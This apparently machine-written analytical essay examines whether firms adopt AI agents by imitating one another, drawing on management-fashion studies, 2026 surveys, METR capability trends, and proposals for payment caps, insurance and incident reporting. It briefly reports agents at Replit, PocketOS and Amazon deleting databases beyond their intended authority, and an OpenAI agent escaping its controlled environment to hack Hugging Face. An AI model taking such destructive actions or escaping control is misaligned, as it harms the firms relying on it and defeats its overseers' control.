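Commonwealth Bank may have been copying Klarna, but nothing on record connects the two. The bank's spokesman said AI was making it easier and faster for customers to get help, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025). The bank announced its cuts about two months after Klarna's chief executive had admitted to lower quality, so if it was copying Klarna's 2024 announcement, it overlooked this 2025 warning.

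Executives do sometimes talk about other firms in general terms. Landymore's *Big Businesses Have a Major Problem With AI* describes a Financial Times analysis of filings and executives' statements from the largest listed US companies. The analysis found that 374 S&P 500 companies had mentioned AI on calls with investors in the past year, mostly in very positive terms and often without saying how it would help. By Landymore's account, the most common justification was that everyone else was using it. Companies that are still experimenting would likely also speak with vague enthusiasm, and the analysis covers AI of every kind, so it can't be used to explain why a particular agent had access to a live database.

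The lack of evidence of imitation in these five cases is only moderately informative, because few executives would admit to copying other firms. Suppose that imitation is the main cause of 30% of failed rollouts and leaves a public trace in half of those. The chance of finding no trace in five randomly chosen failures would be 44%. If imitation were the main cause of 80% of failures and left a trace equally often, the chance would be 8%. The five cases are therefore evidence against imitation being the main cause of nearly every failure, but it could still be the main cause of a substantial minority. Even this conclusion is tentative, because the cases are not a random sample.

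None of the five cases provides evidence that imitation was a cause. Replit, PocketOS and Amazon support the fourth premise, because in each case an agent had more access than the existing safeguards covered, but poor engineering is enough to explain all three. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank provide evidence only of haste or too narrow a focus on cost. At Replit, PocketOS and Amazon, the most useful safeguards already existed or took days to add, so the firms could have used agents more safely without waiting for better technology.

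## How waves of adoption are corrected, and what that predicts for agents

Replit, Railway and Amazon tightened their controls after an agent deleted something it shouldn't have. But a wave of premature adoption corrects itself only if firms that have not had a failure also narrow their agents' authority or add safeguards. The fifth premise of the imitation argument, that failures bring correction, therefore depends on how firms respond to one another's failures.

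### Copying success and dropping what disappoints

*In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) describes a computer simulation in which firms that think they are failing imitate their most successful peers. The firms adopted even worthless innovations in waves.

A simplified example shows how imitation can make adoption rise and then fall. Suppose the results of 100 shops depend only on luck, and half of the shops have a disappointing year. Ten of the 100 use a refund agent, which makes no difference to their profits. If the most successful shop happens to be one of those ten, the roughly 45 disappointed shops without an agent copy it and get one. The next year, the most successful shop happens not to have an agent, so the disappointed shops with agents, about half of the 55, drop theirs. The number of shops with agents has gone from 10 to 55 and then down to about 28.

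Strang and Macy found that these cycles were most robust when an innovation had modest benefits. This is probably because a slightly useful practice is common enough among the best performers to attract imitators, but doesn't help enough to save many of those imitators from a bad year. If agents raise a shop's profit by 2% and its profit normally varies by 20% from year to year, its profit may well fall after it adopts an agent, and the shop may blame the agent. A wave of cancellations therefore wouldn't show that agents were useless or that firms had given them too much authority.

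How quickly failures lead to correction depends on whether firms copy what is common or what visibly succeeds. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) compares these two kinds of imitation in a model of digital adoption. Suppose 60 of 100 shops have refund agents and ten of those 60 lose heavily to fraud. A shop that copies successful peers may drop its agent as soon as it hears of the losses. A shop that copies the majority will keep its agent until enough other shops have dropped theirs, even if it has read about every loss.

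### Retreating together

Rao, Greve and Davis (2001), in *Fool's Gold*, studied when Wall Street analysts, who forecast companies' profits for investors, began and stopped covering companies on the NASDAQ stock market between 1987 and 1994. Analysts were more likely to begin covering a company if others had recently done so. Those who followed others tended to overestimate the company's future profits and were more likely than other analysts to stop covering it later.

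If managers behave like these analysts, firms that adopted agents because their competitors had should be among the first to give them up. But the pattern may have another explanation. Several analysts may start covering a company at once after an unusually good year, and they would probably be disappointed even if they hadn't copied anyone. An analyst can also stop covering a company fairly easily, while a firm that has dismissed its refund clerks can't drop its agent so quickly.

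Firms may also copy one another's decisions to abandon a strategy. In *Jumping Ship*, Greve (1995) studied this among radio stations, which were unsure how well their current strategy or an alternative would do and so looked to other stations for clues. Greve found that abandonment spread among stations that used one another as a reference group, and argued that it spread between markets largely through corporate links.

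Imitation can therefore speed up a retreat from a useful practice as easily as from a harmful one. Suppose a well-known retailer drops its refund agent because a merger has left it with 200 spare clerks. Competitors that don't know the reason may conclude that the agent was losing money. Competitors don't always copy a retreat, however. When JPMorgan took its computing back from IBM, partly because a merger had given it spare data centres, other banks did not quickly follow.

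The arguments for abandoning a technique can also sound better than they are. *Management Fashion: Life Cycle, Triggers, and Collective Learning Processes* (Abrahamson and Fairchild, 1999) examines how people promoted and later discredited quality circles, the workers' meetings that many large American companies adopted and dropped in the 1980s. The promoters were emotional and enthusiastic as the technique spread, and the discussion became more reasoned and qualified as it declined. Abrahamson and Fairchild saw this as a kind of "superstitious" learning, in which people draw lessons that don't reflect what caused the results. A calm article against quality circles was not necessarily better informed than an excited one in favour. *Management Fads, Pedagogies, and other Soft Technologies* (Bendor, Huberman and Wu, 2018) uses quality circles as an example of a technique that firms dropped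 with little conclusive evidence about how well it had worked.

Consultants can add to the disappointment. In a simulation in *Coevolution in management fashion* (Strang, David and Akhlaghpour, 2014), firms' results depended heavily on the consultant they chose. When an innovation became popular, low-quality consultants began to offer it and its results got worse. The better consultants then moved to less crowded fields, which started the next fashion. A firm that hired a poor consultant to install an AI agent could easily blame the agent for the bad results.

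The history of consulting on total quality management is more encouraging. David and Strang (2006), in *When fashion is fleeting*, found that generalists with little technical background tended to offer it during the boom, and that specialists in quality control became more common after the fashion collapsed. If the market for agents develops similarly, a shop that buys an agent after the boom may find it easier to hire someone who understands access controls.

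### Signs of correction in 2026

Two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat in the summer of 2026 suggest that firms were becoming more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the results for organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% either let agents make some changes to live systems after automated tests alone, or were building systems that would allow this within a year. That share fell to 56% in August, while the share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

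The August survey had 140 respondents, and 16% of them worked for organisations without autonomous agents, so the 56% comes from about 118 answers. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and this sample was not random, because the respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The two surveys also questioned separate groups.

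Among people with the final say over AI purchases, the share willing to do without human approval fell from 88% in July to 61% in August. These decision-makers also grew from 44% to 53% of respondents, but that can't explain the overall fall. They were more willing than other respondents in July, so if both groups had kept their July views, the overall figure would have risen to roughly 77%.

The share of respondents using OpenAI's tools for testing agents also rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Few business products spread that fast, so the August respondents probably worked for rather different organisations from the earlier ones, which may explain part of the fall in trust. The question also combined existing practice with plans, which a firm can drop much faster than it can change a working system. In August, 32% of the organisations with agents already allowed unreviewed changes,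 while 24% were only working towards them.

Plumb notes that the surveys don't establish why firms became more cautious. They may have had bad experiences of their own. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before launch, 61% said that at least one agent or language-model feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that affected customers in the past 12 months. Firms may also have reacted to news. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026). The fragility of informational cascades suggests that a single public event could make many firms cautious at once, without any of them copying another's retreat.

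Firms that wanted to keep human approval did not clearly plan to add other safeguards. In August, 30% of respondents expected human review to be the fastest-growing part of their spending on reliability, down from 31% in July. For safety and policy evaluation, which includes testing whether an agent refuses when it should, the share fell from 16% to 11%. Both declines are small enough to be due to chance.

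Many firms may have given their agents little authority that they could later withdraw. Business Standard describes a survey of 500 large firms that the IT company Infosys and the research firm HfS published earlier in the year. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. If these answers are accurate, most of the firms used agents but did not join a wave of giving them authority too early.

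Rice (2026) wrote in *Analyst Take* on 31 March that Gartner clients who had feared missing out on AI were now pausing new ideas to make their current projects deliver. This is one analyst's impression, and it covers AI projects of every kind, not just agents. The pause also doesn't imply that firms are giving agents less authority. Clients' most common question was still how to expand AI across the organisation, and a firm that pauses new projects may move its existing agents from trials to live systems.

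In June 2025, Gartner forecast that firms would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, which is still a year away. The most comparable later figure is from EMA's 2026 survey, which found that large organisations had ended or indefinitely paused about 30% of their agent pilots. Pilots are easier to end than full projects, and a firm may resume one it has paused, so this figure neither confirms nor refutes the forecast.

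Gartner expected agents to keep spreading despite cancellations. In the same announcement, it predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024.

### Five predictions

Most disappointed outsourcing clients kept outsourcing, but on narrower terms, and ERP did not, on average, harm the firms that bought it. If agents follow a similar course, researchers should find the following.

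1. By the end of 2028, more of the firms that let agents act without approval in 2026 will have narrowed the agents' permissions than will have stopped using agents. A survey that followed the same firms would refute this if more of them had stopped.
2. By the end of 2028, agents that handle particular tasks will have met firms' expectations more often than agents that run a whole function, by at least 20 percentage points. In outsourcing the gap was about 40 points. A gap of less than 20 would refute the prediction.
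3. By the end of 2028, firms that take work back from agents will have restored normal service sooner if they kept at least a fifth of the staff who used to do it. The prediction fails if firms that kept nobody recover just as fast.
4. By the end of 2030, studies will show that firms that adopted agents in 2026 were on average at least as profitable in their third year as similar firms without agents, although a few had lost heavily. Clearly lower average profits in the third year would refute this.
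5. Among firms that first give agents broad authority in 2027, those whose main competitors had already done so will be more likely to narrow it by the end of 2028 than those that moved first. Equal rates, or a higher rate among those that moved first, would refute this.

Only the prediction about competitors tests imitation, because the other four could all come true even if every firm had adopted agents on its own evidence. The prediction about competitors is also the least certain, because it relies on evidence about analysts who followed others and on the finding that early ERP adopters gained more. Comparing firms that start in the same year removes some of the effect of better models and lower prices, but researchers would also need to compare firms doing similar work.

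The gap predicted for particular tasks could appear even if broad authority did no harm, because firms will probably give agents limited roles where the work is easiest. The predicted dates are less reliable than the predicted direction of change. Abrahamson and Fairchild concluded that a historically unique combination of forces triggers and shapes each fashion, and no earlier wave involved a technology that improved as fast as agents.

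### Where the comparison with earlier waves weakens

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. A firm that judges agents by a year-old trial is therefore judging a much weaker product than the current one, whereas an outsourcing client in 1995 could still learn a lot from a contract that another firm had signed in 1992.

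Failures caused by immature models should therefore become rarer. In 2025 Gartner's analyst Anushree Verma said that most agentic products had little value, partly because the models of the time were immature. That reason is now much weaker. But better models don't fix poor access control. The token that PocketOS left in its files would have let any agent delete the database.

A shop also can't tell from fast progress on METR's tasks when it can trust an agent with payments. A model that completes a task half the time is far too unreliable to pay 10,000 refunds a month. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says that measuring performance at 99% reliability would take many more tasks, and that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when it scored the work automatically.

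Current models are even weaker on some tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Unusual complaints may require judgment too, so a refund agent could improve quickly on routine cases but more slowly on those a clerk would want to discuss with a colleague.

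The growth rate of the task lengths AI models can handle is better established than the exact length for any given model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's estimates of human times were consistently too high or too low, the task length for a given model could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so an estimate of ten hours could mean anything from about 4 to 23 hours.

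Rapid improvement could also shorten any retreat from agents. A shop that withdraws its agent in March may be offered one in September that can handle tasks three times as long, and will have to decide again whether to adopt. The outsourcing and ERP waves took years to rise and settle. With agents, firms might instead go through several brief periods of enthusiasm and caution.

Dropping an agent also costs less than ending a ten-year contract, as long as somebody can take over the work. *Reinforcement-Driven Spread of Innovations and Fads* (2011) models how the speed of abandonment affects a fad. When people abandon an innovation very quickly, the first adopters leave before they can recruit others, and the fad dies. When they abandon it very slowly, almost everyone adopts it before the fad fades. The longest fads can occur in between, when new adopters replace those who leave at nearly the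 same rate. Making agents easier to drop could therefore lengthen a wave of adoption, if firms still keep them long enough to attract imitators.

Being able to switch off an agent easily helps most with losses that build up gradually. A shop that notices its agent overpaying by $500 a day can stop it within the week. PocketOS could also have switched off its agent at any time, but the agent deleted the database in nine seconds.

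Perhaps the most important difference is that many agents run on the same few models. Suppose that 100 shops each have a 1% chance of a large loss every month. If the losses are independent, there will be about 12 losses in a year, and the chance of none is less than one in 100,000. If they all come from one flaw in a shared model that fraudsters have yet to discover, all 100 shops will have the loss at the same time, and there is an 89% chance that this won't happen in the first year.

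In that case, firms can't correct their mistakes by watching one another, because each would have a good record until the month when they all failed. But a vendor could correct the flaw for every customer at once, much as Railway protected all its customers by delaying deletions made through its API.

### Turning imitation towards safeguards

Abrahamson (1996) urged scholars to help make management fashions a more useful way for firms to learn, as well as studying them. If firms are going to copy one another anyway, scholars could help by changing what firms can see.

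The twelve-country experiment suggests that firms respond to accurate figures about their peers. If a government published only the number of firms using agents, it might encourage more adoption without better protection. It could also publish how many of those firms cap an agent's payments or check its permissions before each action. A fraudster would learn very little about any one firm's defences from these totals.

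Publishing how many firms use a safeguard could backfire when few do. In EMA's survey, only about a third of large organisations limited agents to the access they need, and a manager who learned this might feel less urgency about doing so. Publishers could reduce this risk by printing the figure next to the recommendation of CISA and its allies, to show how far common practice falls short. They should also count the limits that firms' systems enforce, since asking only about written policies would reward firms for writing policies they don't follow.

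Incident reports would help firms learn from failures that now stay hidden. One shop's record is too short to distinguish an 8% monthly risk of loss from a 1% risk. If 100 similar shops reported their losses, they would expect eight in a month at the higher risk and one at the lower. If firms took four or more losses in a month to mean the higher risk, and fewer to mean the lower, they would be right at least 96% of the time.

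That calculation assumes that the losses are independent and that shops report all of them. A flaw in a shared model would produce no reports of losses until it was too late, so reports of near misses and attempted frauds would be more useful. Firms will also hesitate to report anything that customers could use in a lawsuit. A reporting system that keeps names confidential would get more reports, though they would be harder to check.

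Managers can't see the frauds that safeguards prevent, but insurance could give them a visible reason to pay for safeguards. With an 8% monthly chance of losing $2 million, a shop's expected loss is $160,000 a month. An insurer would have to charge at least that much, which is more than the $100,000 that broad authority earns the shop. With safeguards that cut the risk to 1%, the premium could be close to $20,000, a saving of about $140,000 a month.

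Insurance has this effect only if the premium depends on the safeguards. If an insurer charged every shop $90,000, careless shops would pay far less than their expected losses, and careful shops would pay more than four times theirs. The careful shops would probably leave, and the careless ones would have little reason to improve.

The simulation by Yuan and colleagues, in which a language model stands in for managers, leaves out this problem. When firms could insure part of their losses, about 84% were using AI at the end, compared with 75% when they could not. Across the three pairs of runs, four firms went bankrupt with insurance and 13 without it. But the simulation held constant the tendencies of insured firms to become less careful and of the riskiest firms to buy the most insurance. The results suggest that insurance could speed up adoption and help firms survive, but not that it would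 lead them to add safeguards.

Failures of a shared model are also hard to insure. An insurer that collects $20,000 a month from each of 100 shops receives $2 million a month, enough to cover one shop's loss. If all 100 shops fail together, it owes $200 million. It would need either large reserves or a limit on what it pays for any one event, which would leave shops to bear the rest.

In *Innovating Mindfully with Information Technology*, Swanson and Ramiller (2004) proposed a remedy that firms can use on their own. They called a firm mindful when it reasons about a new technology from the facts of its own situation rather than following others without doing so. A mindful shop would still look at its competitors, but also ask whether it has a fraud team like theirs and could survive losses like theirs. Dayos did something similar with its IT requests.

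A shop with three employees can't test an agent against every known fraud, so copying a careful shop of the same size may be the best it can do. Trade associations and vendors could do the testing once for many such shops, but their advice would need to include the conditions under which it applies, such as the largest loss a shop could afford.

Widening an agent's authority in stages helps even a shop that can't estimate the risk. If the agent normally pays out $10,000 a day, the shop could stop all payments once the daily total reaches $15,000. A fraud that began overnight would then cost no more than $15,000 before somebody looked at it, however likely it was. The cap must be part of the payment system, not just an instruction to the agent.

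Stages could also make imitation safer if firms announced the conditions for each one. For example, a retailer could say that its agent now pays refunds of up to $100 on its own, after 50,000 refunds with independent checks. That would be more useful for competitors to copy than a claim that the agent is autonomous. The retailer would also have to announce when it lowered the limit, or competitors would see only the increases.

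### The cost of delay

Each of these remedies can slow firms down, and waiting also costs money. Suppose the shop with $2 million at stake has to pay $30,000 a month for better safeguards. Once they are ready, broad authority earns $50,000 a month after paying for them and narrow authority earns $38,000, so each month of unnecessary delay costs the shop $12,000. Granting broad authority before the safeguards are ready costs it $98,000 a month compared with narrow authority, so moving one month too early costs about as much as moving eight months too late.

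The balance is different for the shop whose largest loss would be $500,000. It gains $22,000 a month by granting broad authority at once, so a rule that made every shop wait for better safeguards would cost it $264,000 in a year. Customers would also lose if they had to wait three days for refunds that an agent could safely pay in a minute. A rule that depended on how much a shop could lose, or on how easily it could reverse a payment, would avoid much of this harm.

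Caution can spread by imitation too. If every shop waits for others to show that refund agents are safe, nobody produces the evidence they are waiting for. A shop can instead let its agent handle small refunds and have a clerk check a random sample of them. That way it can start earning money from the agent while it finds out how often the agent is wrong. If it publishes the error rate, other shops can learn from its experience without taking the same risk.
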